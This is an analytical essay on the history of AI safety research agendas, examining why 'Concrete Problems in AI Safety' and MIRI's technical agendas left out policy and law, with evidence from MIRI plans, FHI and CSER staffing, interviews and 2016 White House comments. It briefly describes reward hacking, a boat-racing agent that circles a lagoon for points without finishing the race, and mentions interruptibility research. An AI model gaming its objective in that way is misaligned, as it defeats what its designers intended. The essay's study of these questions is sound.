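The problem persists ten years later. The NTSB (2026) found that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system had contributed to two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. The monitoring software could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at an object that blocked the view, such as a phone. Engineers can improve that software, but they cannot make carmakers install it. The NTSB also found that there were no federal performance standards for such systems.

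Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix, which had released customers' records for a contest to improve its film recommendations. They suggest that Netflix might not have compromised without the unusually strong protection American law gives video records. They contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal pressure and have changed little. They argue that it is a mistake to assume designers mean well, because the people who control a system often decide whose losses matter and sometimes harm others knowingly. The case fits the original problem poorly, because the company released the records and no AI system misbehaved. Amodei and colleagues would probably classify it as a privacy problem, but it is a real example of foreseen harm, which their definition handles badly.

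The case study for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe say that the project closed because Watson could not adapt to new evidence, and give the example of a drug that regulators approved on results from only 55 patients. This can't be quite right, since they date the drug's breakthrough to 2018 but cite a 2017 report for the closure. The rest of the story fits "Concrete Problems" rather well, because the paper warns against this kind of convenient substitute for the real objective. Raji and Dobbe add that the hospital's problem may have been unsuitable for machine learning. Somebody has to decide whether a problem is suitable before any designer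 chooses an objective function.

They conclude that safety research should start from real cases, study how engineers actually specify, build and maintain systems, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe. They chose their four cases to fit the problems, so the cases cannot show how often management or weak regulation is the main cause of an accident. The cases do show that a classification based on design errors can miss causes that investigators consider important.

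### A limit on one paper, or on the field?

Researchers may choose what a paper covers, and that seems a sufficient defence of leaving policy out of this one. Amodei and colleagues promised only "a few concrete safety problems". They wrote that even good methods for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing, and they welcomed work that crossed the boundaries of their subject. Readers could not reasonably expect a paper on five problems for machine learning researchers to explain how Uber managed its staff.

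"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that public discussions often call the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", and it uses that name in its title. If AI safety means preventing accidents, and accidents come from mistakes in design, then research on licensing or liability is not AI safety research, however much it might reduce the number of people AI systems hurt. This exclusion was probably unintended. But other researchers used the paper as a guide to the field, and Raji and Dobbe chose to discuss it because its classification was commonly cited.

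Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), suggests that the boundary of AI safety has since moved, though not towards policy. They surveyed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, and "Concrete Problems" was one of eleven influential works from which they traced others. They argue for a broad and inclusive idea of AI safety, and sort the risks into eight types. The types still include unsafe exploration and changing data distributions, but also attacks on AI systems, privacy violations and the difficulty of seeing how a model works, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside as security, privacy and transparency.

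Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also asked which remedies researchers propose, and gave "governance recommendations" as an example. Their categories of research range from algorithms and simulations to design frameworks and philosophy, but include none for law or policy. They put a paper on whether AI systems could be legal persons under philosophy.

This is partly a result of the search method. The search stopped in November 2023 and excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI *algorithms*. That rule could easily have excluded a study of who should pay when a robot injures somebody, even if its findings would have made robots safer.

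## Did MIRI leave policy to other organisations?

At least four times between April 2013 and the spring of 2015, MIRI said it was giving up some work partly because other organisations were already doing some of it or were better placed to do it. But it said this when discussing its own plans, not in either agenda, and it was mostly referring to strategic research in general, of which policy was only a part.

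### How the plans changed

MIRI used to run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and teach courses in rational thinking. By April 2013 Singularity University had acquired the conference, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had taken over the courses. That month MIRI announced that it would also do less public outreach. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. It also noted that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, had recently increased its outreach, and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was starting to do the same at Cambridge. MIRI said it could not match the prestige of either university.

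MIRI did not yet use this argument for strategic research. It was pleased that FHI was doing some, but did not give that as a reason to do less itself. Instead, it cited the difficulty of purchasing such research and its own "comparative advantage" in Friendly AI research, its name at the time for work on alignment. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject, and MIRI had become a hub for it by hosting workshops.

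Muehlhauser extended the argument to strategy at the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt. According to MIRI's published transcript, he said that MIRI had spent most of its history on things like strategic research and community-building, which CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism were now doing. This was probably not his main reason, since it came at the end of a list that had earlier included the need for MIRI to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He also did not think that turning to mathematics meant giving up on strategy entirely, because he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems, such as how much further a team that can already build a powerful AI has to go to build a friendly one.

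MIRI's clearest statement on this came in June 2014, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*. MIRI said it would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most strategic work to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI [the Future of Life Institute] if they hire researchers", and to some others.

In the same plan, MIRI promised an overview of its technical agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein delivered in December. MIRI listed the overview among its recruitment activities and described itself as the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. A section on policy would have attracted people to work that MIRI had just decided to leave to other organisations. MIRI never gave this as the reason for omitting policy from the agenda, but the inference is fairly strong because the decision and the overview were part of the same plan.

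In its spring 2015 review of 2014, MIRI credited FHI, CSER, FLI and others with using their comparative advantages in outreach, coalition-building and "interfacing with policymakers". In a footnote, MIRI acknowledged that there are also "forecasting and political challenges", but said it had chosen to specialise in the technical ones. This is the closest MIRI came to saying that policy was other organisations' job. But it did not say who was working out what to tell policymakers, which is a different task from talking to them.

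### Comparative advantage

An organisation has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it would give up less of its other work to do it than somebody else would. Being the best at that kind of work is neither necessary nor sufficient.

In an invented example, Alpha can write either ten mathematics papers or four policy papers in a year, and Beta can write either two mathematics papers or four policy papers. Alpha is better than Beta at mathematics and just as good at policy. But Alpha gives up two and a half mathematics papers for each policy paper it writes, while Beta gives up only half of one. Alpha therefore has the comparative advantage in mathematics, and Beta has it in policy.

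| What the two organisations do | Mathematics papers | Policy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Each divides its time equally | 6 | 4 |
| Alpha does only mathematics, Beta only policy | 10 | 4 |
| Alpha does only mathematics, Beta spends a quarter of its time on policy and the rest on pandemics | 10 | 1 |
| Alpha divides its time equally, Beta spends a quarter of its time on policy and the rest on pandemics | 5 | 3 |

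If Beta writes its share of the policy papers, specialising produces four more mathematics papers and no fewer policy papers. If Beta is busy with pandemics instead, Alpha has to choose between five more mathematics papers and two more policy papers. Alpha still has the same comparative advantage, but that is no longer enough to decide what it should do. If only one policy paper exists, a second and third may well be worth more than five more mathematics papers.

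MIRI published no estimates like these. The words "if they hire researchers" suggest that it knew the argument depended on what the others did.

### Did the others do their share?

FHI was the only one of the three with a research staff when MIRI made its plan. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, reports that it had twelve staff, nine of them researchers, and an annual budget of about £700,000. (Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers of a possible bias. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to manage both FHI and CSER.)

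Not all nine worked on AI, let alone on AI policy. FHI also studied population ethics, human enhancement and why nobody has found alien life. More than 80% of its money came from industry and academic funders, mostly through two large projects. Only Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while the funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on the other researchers. FHI would have liked to hire four of the applicants for one recent post, but could pay for only one.

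Still, FHI counted over 20 publications and policy reports for 2014. The most important was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is as much about strategy as technical safety. In 2013, FHI researchers had also written a mathematical model of a race to build AI, which is close to the question MIRI's agenda left out about two rival companies. In 2014, Dewey wrote about strategies for dealing with very rapid growth in AI capabilities.

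Most of FHI's advice to governments in 2014 was less specific. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014), a policy brief, explains why markets and politics have produced too little regulation of extreme risks from new technologies, and offers some proposals. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, covers AI alongside biotechnology and geoengineering. These publications probably helped bring AI risk to officials' attention, but they are not a programme of research on AI policy.

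CSER could do much less. According to Beckstead, its research programmes had not begun by April 2014. Its three founders all had other full-time jobs, and its first priority was raising money. In March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers. A few weeks later Hebden (2015) wrote in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that the centre "isn't really there", at least as a physical place, though it expected three postdocs by the summer.

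CSER met MIRI's condition about hiring rather late. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports growth from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. Their subjects included biotechnology, population ethics and the law of disasters. One worked on decision theory for advanced AI, which is much closer to MIRI's own subject than to policy. All three technical agendas were already out when CSER listed "strategy and policy in AI" among its additional priorities for the coming year.

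The Future of Life Institute (FLI) met the condition by paying other people to do research. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) describes its own team as almost all unpaid volunteers. The grants it recommended in 2015 included about $117,000 for Peter Asaro to study the regulation of autonomous artificial agents, about $137,000 for Heather Roff to study autonomous weapons, and $1.5 million, about a fifth of the whole programme, for Bostrom to set up a centre for research on AI strategy. MIRI also received two grants, $250,000 for the work in its technical agenda and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI.

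Bostrom's centre, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge, was much closer to what MIRI's plan needed. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes its aim as developing policies for governments and industry well before anybody could build superintelligent systems. Kumar lists three publications, all dated April 2016. Bostrom examined whether AI developers should share their work openly, and Toby Ord drafted a paper on lessons for AI from the history of the atomic bomb. The third, "Safely Interruptible Agents", is about how to interrupt a learning system without it learning from the interruption, so the policy centre was also doing some of the technical work that fell to MIRI in the division of labour.

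The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* complements MIRI's claim by saying that FHI has a comparative advantage in AI strategy. That year FHI released three papers on openness, policy and strategy, and hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow. It had grown to about 24 people, including associates and support staff. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee, which in October recommended a standing commission on AI. Cambridge was growing too, as a partner in a new centre on the future of AI. The centre had won a £10 million grant in December 2015 but did not plan to start recruiting its first postdocs, including one for AI policy, until late 2016.

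*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that MIRI and FHI did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014. They spent $1.75 million between them, split roughly equally between technical research at MIRI and broader strategy at FHI. So the two organisations did divide the work when MIRI wrote its first agenda, though much of FHI's half was not about policy. In 2016 total spending doubled to about $6.6 million, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%, and FHI, with Bostrom's new centre, was still the only large group working on it. These figures are rough, and they leave out people working on near-term AI policy, such as the law of self-driving cars.

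The condition therefore held only partly in December 2014. FHI was doing its share as far as its funders allowed, but CSER and FLI were not yet doing theirs. Soares seems to have thought this was not enough. In June 2015 he named policy work and international coordination as work that nobody was doing but somebody should. By then, MIRI had been relying on other organisations for it for at least a year.

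MIRI's choice may still have been reasonable. At the start of 2014 it had one full-time technical researcher, while FHI had nine researchers of various kinds. Moving MIRI's only mathematician to policy would have been a strange way to fill the gap. MIRI had four such researchers by the following spring and could have reconsidered then, but it continued to focus on technical research.

### What MIRI kept doing

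MIRI continued strategic research after it announced the handover. For 2014 it counted fifteen strategic analyses, five papers or chapters and 54 expert interviews, compared with fourteen technical papers and reports. It had begun nearly all the interviews in 2013 or early 2014, and in mid-2014 it made them a lower priority because they were yielding less and less. MIRI was also happy to support more strategic research if a donor earmarked money for it and the work needed little management. AI Impacts worked on this basis.

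These totals exaggerate how much policy work MIRI did. The titles of the analyses include "The world's distribution of computation", "Is my view contrarian?" and "The Financial Times story on MIRI". One of the five papers is about selecting embryos for intelligence. Not one of the twenty titles mentions law, regulation or government. An analysis called "AGI outcomes and civilizational competence" comes closest, and continues an earlier MIRI study of how well policy-makers would handle advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.)

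Others had already surveyed some of the policy options. In April 2013 MIRI cited a forthcoming article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy as one reason not to do much work explaining existing ideas that year. The article, "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk", reviews proposals for dealing with the danger, including both societal measures, such as regulating research, and ways of constraining or designing the systems themselves. A reader of MIRI's agenda who wanted to know about policy could have started there, but the article doesn't list questions for researchers.

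Muehlhauser did write a list of possible strategic research projects. FLI used it in a document for people thinking of applying for its grants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which thanks him for the list and thanks Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. The survey does not mark which questions came from Muehlhauser, but it has whole sections on forecasting and on policy that the better-known priorities document lacks. Among other things, it asks:

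- under what conditions governments would ban or nationalise AI projects, and what would follow
- what happens when one country restricts a technology and others invest heavily in it
- how large a project can become and still stay secret, with the Manhattan Project as one case to study
- whether monitoring should focus on software, hardware, projects or individuals
- what has made international collaboration work elsewhere, for example on the International Space Station

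These questions are about general AI, so they are much closer to MIRI's concerns than the priorities document's questions about jobs and self-driving cars. They also show that in early 2015 researchers could already write down policy questions about very advanced AI.

The survey makes MIRI's omission of policy look less like neglect, because MIRI's executive director had supplied strategic questions to an organisation that was about to give out $7 million. Applicants could read the technical and strategic questions side by side. Division of labour explains what the agenda covered better than it explains who was doing the research, because in early 2015 there were more good policy questions than people working on them.

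### The authors of "Concrete Problems"

Amodei and Steinhardt heard Muehlhauser make this argument in October 2013, nearly three years before "Concrete Problems" came out. When he invited objections, Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and both questioned whether safety had to be designed into a system from the start. Steinhardt thought that approach would need less technical work but much more outreach. Neither objected then to leaving strategy to other groups.

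"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives only scope as a reason for leaving policy out. Its authors said they supported policy work, presumably by other people, but the record does not show whether they had a division of labour in mind. Leaving a topic out did not necessarily mean leaving it to others, because the paper's list of excluded topics includes subjects that Olah and Steinhardt were working on themselves.

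## Was a purely technical agenda meant to win over researchers?

MIRI gave winning over researchers as a reason in April 2013, when it explained why it was moving from strategic research to mathematics. Amodei and his co-authors have described how they also tried to win researchers over. They thought talk of superintelligence would put researchers off, and their explanations of why they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not mention policy or law.

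### Mathematics and academic "traction"

MIRI argued that mathematics could get academic "traction" more easily than strategic research. Strategic research on AI risk spans several disciplines and has to be speculative. It also depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share, and MIRI gave four examples:

- causal functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of
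- agnosticism about timelines, the view that nobody can say with much confidence when advanced AI will arrive
- the fragility of value, the idea that a future without even one part of what people care about could be nearly worthless
- the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal

A political scientist who thinks any very intelligent machine would work out what is right has little reason to study how governments should prepare for a machine that doesn't. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without a view on any of this, or even thinking the problem matters to society.

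At the time, Yudkowsky was writing up a problem that a logician could try to solve without ever having thought about AI risk. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version will behave well. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. Martin Löb showed that if a mathematical system of the usual kind could prove, for every statement, that its own proofs of that statement are reliable, it could prove every statement, including the false ones. The program can therefore do this only for a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, so it loses some reasoning power with each replacement.

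MIRI's evidence for the argument was an anecdote. MIRI had posted a draft of a recent mathematical result on its blog, and within hours Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. That is impressive for a small nonprofit outside the universities, but commenting on a draft takes much less commitment than working on the next problem.

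By June 2014, MIRI had learned that newcomers to its workshops found it difficult to contribute and needed better tutorials and more time. It had also noticed that the people who contributed most had read and been influenced by a long series of Yudkowsky's online essays, which it planned to publish as a book. Perhaps readers of the essays were the people most likely to come to a MIRI workshop. Still, MIRI seems to have found it easier to interest outside mathematicians in its problems than to get them to produce research.

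### What MIRI's leaders hoped for

Muehlhauser repeated the argument at the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt. In MIRI's published transcript, he says technical research gets much more traction with academia than strategic research does, and also seems to attract very intelligent people more easily. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about strategic issues as well as technical ones, so he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and getting some of the workshop participants to join.

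So for Muehlhauser, mathematics was partly a way to recruit people to think about strategy. Ending the 2014 agenda with a few policy problems might have served that purpose well, once the mathematics had attracted readers.

Yudkowsky also favored mathematical work but had less interest in persuading the wider field. He told the same meeting that he had never had much hope of taking a set of results to some AI project 30 years later and getting it to make its system safe. He said the people MIRI was trying to gather would mostly do research themselves and were not there to influence others.

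By June 2014, MIRI had heard that AI researchers were beginning to say the problem looked important, and to ask what the technical research agenda was and what they and their students could do. MIRI credited this to outreach by the Future of Humanity Institute and others, and to Russell's discussions at AI conferences. The report is second-hand, and MIRI does not say how many researchers had asked. Their questions also support a different argument from the one about Gowers. In 2013 MIRI hoped mathematicians would enjoy its problems whether or not they cared about AI risk, whereas these researchers already cared and needed something to work on.

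Computer science professors need thesis topics that their departments can assess, so MIRI had good reason to lead with technical problems. But MIRI never said that a page on policy would have deterred them.

The argument about traction also does not neatly separate technical problems from policy problems. It counts against questions that are vague or depend on unusual assumptions, and in 2014 that included many policy questions about superintelligence, but not all of them. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had already written a mathematical model of a race to build AI, and a game theorist could have improved it without accepting any claims about superintelligence. MIRI also used the argument to put mathematics ahead of philosophy, yet its 2014 agenda included a philosophical problem. Poor traction was evidently not enough to exclude a subject from the agenda, though it may have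 been enough to keep most of MIRI's budget from going to it.

### What "Concrete Problems" calls speculative

Amodei and colleagues complain that public discussion of accidents has concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective function. They think people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cite two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written responses to Bostrom's book.

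This passage is good evidence that its authors wanted to be credible when they wrote about AI risk, but it is not evidence that they dropped policy for the sake of credibility. The complaint is about how people discuss accidents, and just before it "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses strong support for work on policy. The policy research it cites is mostly about automation and jobs, which was a respectable subject for economists.

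Many AI researchers were impatient with long-term worries in 2016. Conn, who had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer, noticed that speakers often insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues. Conn also cited Andrew Ng of the Chinese internet company Baidu, who had compared worrying about distant problems to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But the researchers at the symposia had agreed to speak at government events, so whatever they thought of superintelligence, they can hardly have regarded all talk of AI and government as disreputable.

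The desire for credibility can therefore explain why "Concrete Problems" omits the governance of superintelligent systems, and it explains equally well why the paper omits technical problems that arise only with such systems. It does not explain why a paper about cleaning robots omits liability for them.

### How the authors explained the paper

The June 2016 announcements of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are about persuading machine learning researchers. Olah wrote on Google's research blog that it was essential to ground concerns about AI in real machine learning research. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and hoped the paper would inspire more people to try. Neither announcement mentions policy or law.

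Amodei gave a longer explanation that August, in the conversation with Baum that Conn introduced. He wanted the paper to fall between two existing bodies of writing. In the first, machine learning researchers had studied various ways systems fail, but their papers had little to do with one another, often dealt with a single application, and needed updating for recent neural networks. In the second, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, writing from outside the field, had warned about machines smarter than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but believed researchers should for now stick to systems like those they could already build.

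Amodei was blunter about his audience a year later, when Wiblin (2017) asked him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* what had prompted the paper. He said the machine learning community was "a little bit confused" and largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators. Even those who knew better, he said, worried that people who talked about safety would feed this fear. Amodei thought this was silly, because researchers could obviously make systems more reliable without frightening anybody. He also thought they should stop bringing up AGI with every other word.

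He told Wiblin that many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted anyone could usefully work on safety yet, and that he had been trying to change their minds with "Concrete Problems" and a newer paper on learning human preferences. Some now saw how to do such work. Others replied that it was just machine learning, and they could not see what it had to do with AGI.

Appealing to sceptics was only one reason for Amodei's preference for experiments. He also believes that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and that people fool themselves when no experiment can correct them. One of his examples is a boat-racing game in which a player earns points by hitting targets along the course. A program trained to maximise points found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race. People could watch a badly chosen objective produce strange behaviour, rather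 than speculate about whether it could. Amodei would probably have chosen problems of this kind even for readers who already agreed with him, so the search for credibility explains less of the paper's scope than it first seems to.

Amodei does not mention policy in either of his explanations of why he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." He had something of an opening in 2016, when Baum brought up legal liability, but Baum then asked him to say more about the paper, and he did. In 2017 he mentioned that OpenAI's safety team thought a little about how to cooperate with policymakers, but he was describing the team's work at the time.

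Amodei told Baum that he and some colleagues were also interested in fairness and in the economic effects of machine learning. He said that people differed over which of these problems to work on themselves, but that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on them. He did not mention law, but if AI researchers had no objection to research on economic effects, they probably would not have stopped reading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at a paragraph about insurance.

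"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was very well received. Amodei was pleased that even Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and vocal sceptic about long-term AI risk, had told a journalist that its authors were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei explained that sceptics had mostly objected to vagueness, and the paper described problems that a researcher could sit down and write about. Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were, though he was a friend of several of its authors.

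### "Almost a kind of political project"

The most revealing account came years later in *Building Anthropic*, a video from Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei, Olah and several colleagues founded. The transcript does not name the speakers. One founder, evidently Amodei, recalls that he and Olah started writing down open problems while he was putting off another project. The next speaker, who seems from context to be Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project".

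He uses "political" to mean winning support among researchers, not influencing governments. Many people did not take safety seriously then. The plan was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from different institutions. He also spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. He now doesn't think the paper's problems were quite the right ones, but he values it as an exercise in building consensus.

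If the aim was consensus, whether a problem was included would have depended partly on whether machine learning researchers found it reasonable. Those researchers knew from experience that a speech recogniser trained on American accents does badly on Indian ones. Probably few of them knew much about liability, and they may well have disagreed about regulation. So a search for consensus could have kept out a policy problem if anyone had proposed one.

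The idea that policy and law were left out to win over researchers is an inference, because neither Olah nor Amodei mentions either subject when telling the story. They were also recalling events from years earlier, in a company's video about itself, though their account fits what Amodei said in 2016 and 2017.

Another founder, who came to AI from physics, remembers AI researchers as "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", when earlier promises had failed and funding and interest dried up. Ambitious ideas seemed forbidden, including the one that caring about safety required, that AI could become really powerful. Again the taboo was on taking powerful AI seriously, and it would have applied to mathematicians and lawyers alike.

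### Did Google influence the scope?

Google had an interest in how the paper came across. The authors, three of whom belonged to the Google Brain team, thank the team for "encouraging us to publish this work". MIT Technology Review described Google as "heavily invested" in AI and as looking for a "middle way", at a time when some experts thought that speculation about superintelligent software was harming their field. The coverage was flattering, and Amodei recalled headlines along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns".

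Google's commercial interests could explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out liability, though this is speculation. Google was developing self-driving cars and had recently apologised for its photo application. Research questions about liability would have invited readers to think about these products, unlike the paper's questions about vases and wet mops.

This theory has some weaknesses, though. None of the authors' accounts supports it, and half the authors worked elsewhere. The paper openly supports policy research and cites Calo's article on lawsuits over robots, a citation that a nervous legal department could easily have cut. However, Calo wanted to protect the makers, so the lawyers might have welcomed it. MIRI, which had no products to protect, also left policy out.

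The recollections in Anthropic's video offer a little evidence for the other side. A founder who was a journalist in 2015 remembers dealing with Google's press office when trying to interview Amodei at a conference. Olah's long effort to persuade his colleagues also suggests that publication was not a formality. Both stories are consistent with people at Google being careful about what they said on AI safety. But the first has nothing to do with the paper's contents, and in the second Olah was persuading other researchers, not managers or lawyers.

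Amodei had moved to OpenAI before he gave either interview. He talked freely about the photo app's offensive mistake and did not mention any restriction on the paper. Former employees are often discreet, so his silence is weak evidence against Google's influence. A draft with a policy section that was later removed would be much stronger evidence for it, as would a statement from someone who reviewed the paper for Google.

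The authors may also have avoided awkward subjects without being asked. This is hard to rule out because it would leave no evidence, but there is no particular reason to believe it.

### Did law cost the 2015 document its support?

The 2015 priorities document had a section on law, and thousands of people signed the open letter that it accompanied. This is evidence that such a section did not make an AI safety agenda less credible. Amodei and colleagues cite the letter and say that many members of the research community had signed it, so they knew when they wrote "Concrete Problems" that AI researchers would endorse a programme that included law. Taylor and her co-authors must have known it too.

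Soares and Fallenstein could not have known this in December 2014, because the letter came out a few weeks after their agenda. MIRI also had more reason to worry about its reputation than Russell, an eminent professor who could probably add a page on law to an AI agenda without anybody doubting that he understood AI.

A researcher could also have signed the letter without reading the section on liability, or while thinking it a waste of time. But Olah needed the people at Google Brain to actually agree that a short list of specific problems was worth working on.

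The signatures are therefore decent evidence that research on the law of self-driving cars would not have put AI researchers off. They are much weaker evidence of how researchers would have reacted to work on policy for superintelligence, because the priorities document discussed economics and law only for the short term. The Future of Life Institute's longer survey of research questions did cover such policy, but it was a guide for grant applicants, and nobody asked researchers to sign it.

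## Did the authors think it was too early for policy?

In July 2016 MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation of AI, and researchers at Oxford told the White House that regulating AI because of long-term dangers would be premature. That belief would explain why a research agenda left policy out only if its authors also thought it was too early to study policy. Someone could easily hold the first view without the second, since a government that regulates too early may ban something harmless or get stuck with a bad rule, while a researcher who starts too early mostly wastes some time. Not knowing which rules to write is also a fairly good reason to start studying the question.

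### What MIRI told the White House

The best evidence comes from a public consultation in June 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked how the United States should prepare for AI. Its list of topics began with the legal and governance implications of AI and included safety and the most important gaps in research. OSTP limited replies to 2,000 words, set a deadline of 22 July and let people choose which questions to answer (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2016). Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, reported 161 responses, which the office published together as *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The deadline fell a month after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out and five days before MIRI announced its second agenda, so the comments show what people thought around the time both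 appeared.

Soares wrote MIRI's main comment, which mostly explains why advanced AI may be hard to control and which technical research would help. In a short final section on "coordination prospects", he writes, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space". His reasons were that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could do a lot of good in the near future, for instance by saving lives. He wanted the effort to go into "interdisciplinary technical research" instead, by which he seems to have meant machine learning, program verification and the mathematical study of agents.

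This was not a new position. At a Washington panel in mid-2015, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares said that the call to action was not "Stop doing AI", and complained that very little time went into safety compared with capabilities. (By September 2025 he had changed his mind, and Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed his argument that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligent AI.)

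Soares also recommended some policies in the same section of the 2016 comment, so MIRI had views on policy while it was finishing an agenda that left it out. He thought that people who fear losing a race have more reason to cut corners on safety. In the long term, he wanted policymakers to use incentives to get developers to cooperate, perhaps through projects shared by several countries or companies. He also wrote that any policy on AI's social impact should first make sure that nobody deploys transformative systems out of fear or in haste.

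Soares does not say what the incentives should be. A government could, for example, pay for joint projects or buy AI systems only from companies that share their safety research, and one of these might work much better than the other. Somebody would have had to study which one. Soares doesn't ask for such a study, but he doesn't say it was too early for one either.

Soares comes closest to giving a reason for waiting when he calls technical research "the best available tool" for now, both for addressing concerns about advanced AI and for learning what else needs doing. This suggests doing the technical work first and turning to policy once the results are in. That order makes some sense, because the temptation to skip safety work in a race depends on how expensive the work is, and nobody knew that. But Soares was telling a government where to put its effort, and he could think technical research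 was the best tool without thinking the others should wait.

Critch, a co-author of MIRI's second agenda, sent his own comment, in which he predicted two problems with how institutions would handle AI safety. One was that campaigners might alarm the public before experts had had time to think. He warned that experts who suddenly face public criticism may become defensive and settle on snap judgements, such as that the problem is too far away to be worth thinking about. He proposed letting scientists discuss AI safety first, at conferences led by people like Russell.

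The other problem was a race between companies or governments to build general AI. Critch called this "extremely important to avoid", but wrote that he did not yet know how best to get countries and companies to cooperate. He thought developers would have to be ready to cooperate once AI passed certain milestones, so somebody would have to prepare them before then.

This is an open research problem in policy, and Critch, who co-wrote the agenda, described it within about a month of the agenda's release. He did not ask for research on it, even though he was answering a question about how to encourage multidisciplinary research. His worry about public alarm might explain some reluctance. It is a good reason not to campaign for regulation too early, and perhaps not to publish draft laws, but a much weaker reason not to study how two rival companies could check that each was keeping its promises.

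### What the other comments show

Several other organisations also asked mainly for technical research, though they differed over rules.

| Comment | Rules and other policies | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, for MIRI | No broad regulation; in the long term, incentives for developers to cooperate | Technical research on safety and control |
| Critch | No stated view on regulation; developers must avoid a race | Technical research on aligning very capable systems |
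| Future of Humanity Institute | No regulation on account of long-term concerns | Technical research on safety |
| Future of Life Institute | An international agreement on autonomous weapons; in the long term, policies that encourage cooperation | Mostly technical research, but also economics, ethics and policy |
| Google | Cautious regulation, led by expert agencies in their own areas | Engineering research on safety and bias |
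| OpenAI | Government plans for sudden mass unemployment | Alignment, security and privacy |

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the most emphatic. Bostrom, who submitted its comment, called regulation on account of long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable", because AI systems were not nearly powerful enough to threaten society on a large scale and might not be for decades. He was also writing for his new Oxford and Cambridge centre, which existed to work on AI policy in advance. The group included political scientists, and in the past year it had informally advised the British prime minister's office and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore, among others. They clearly thought it was too early to regulate but not to study policy.

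Even a centre for AI policy asked the government to pay for technical research. It highlighted four "shovel ready" topics, two of which (scalable oversight and reward hacking) are among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". On subjects closer to its own, it only suggested that officials keep in touch with groups already assessing the risks. MIRI's similar request for technical funding is therefore poor evidence that MIRI thought policy research was premature.

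The Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned about races in almost the same words as MIRI. One organisation probably borrowed from the other, or they shared a draft, so the two comments should not count as independent opinions. But FLI left out MIRI's advice against broad regulation, and it asked for more money for research that companies neglect, including research on the policy implications of AI. Yet it evidently forgot policy when it then listed research topics. All eighteen were technical, although one of the documents it was summarising, the 2015 priorities document, had sections on economics and law.

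FLI called one legal question, whether robots should have rights, premature to discuss. None of the three technical agendas contains a similar remark about regulation or treaties.

The comments are less direct evidence of what the "Concrete Problems" authors thought. Google called machine learning "still nascent", asked for a "cautious and nuanced regulatory approach", and cited "Concrete Problems" as an example of the engineering research it wanted. But none of the paper's authors signed Google's comment, and Google has an obvious interest in light regulation because it sells AI products.

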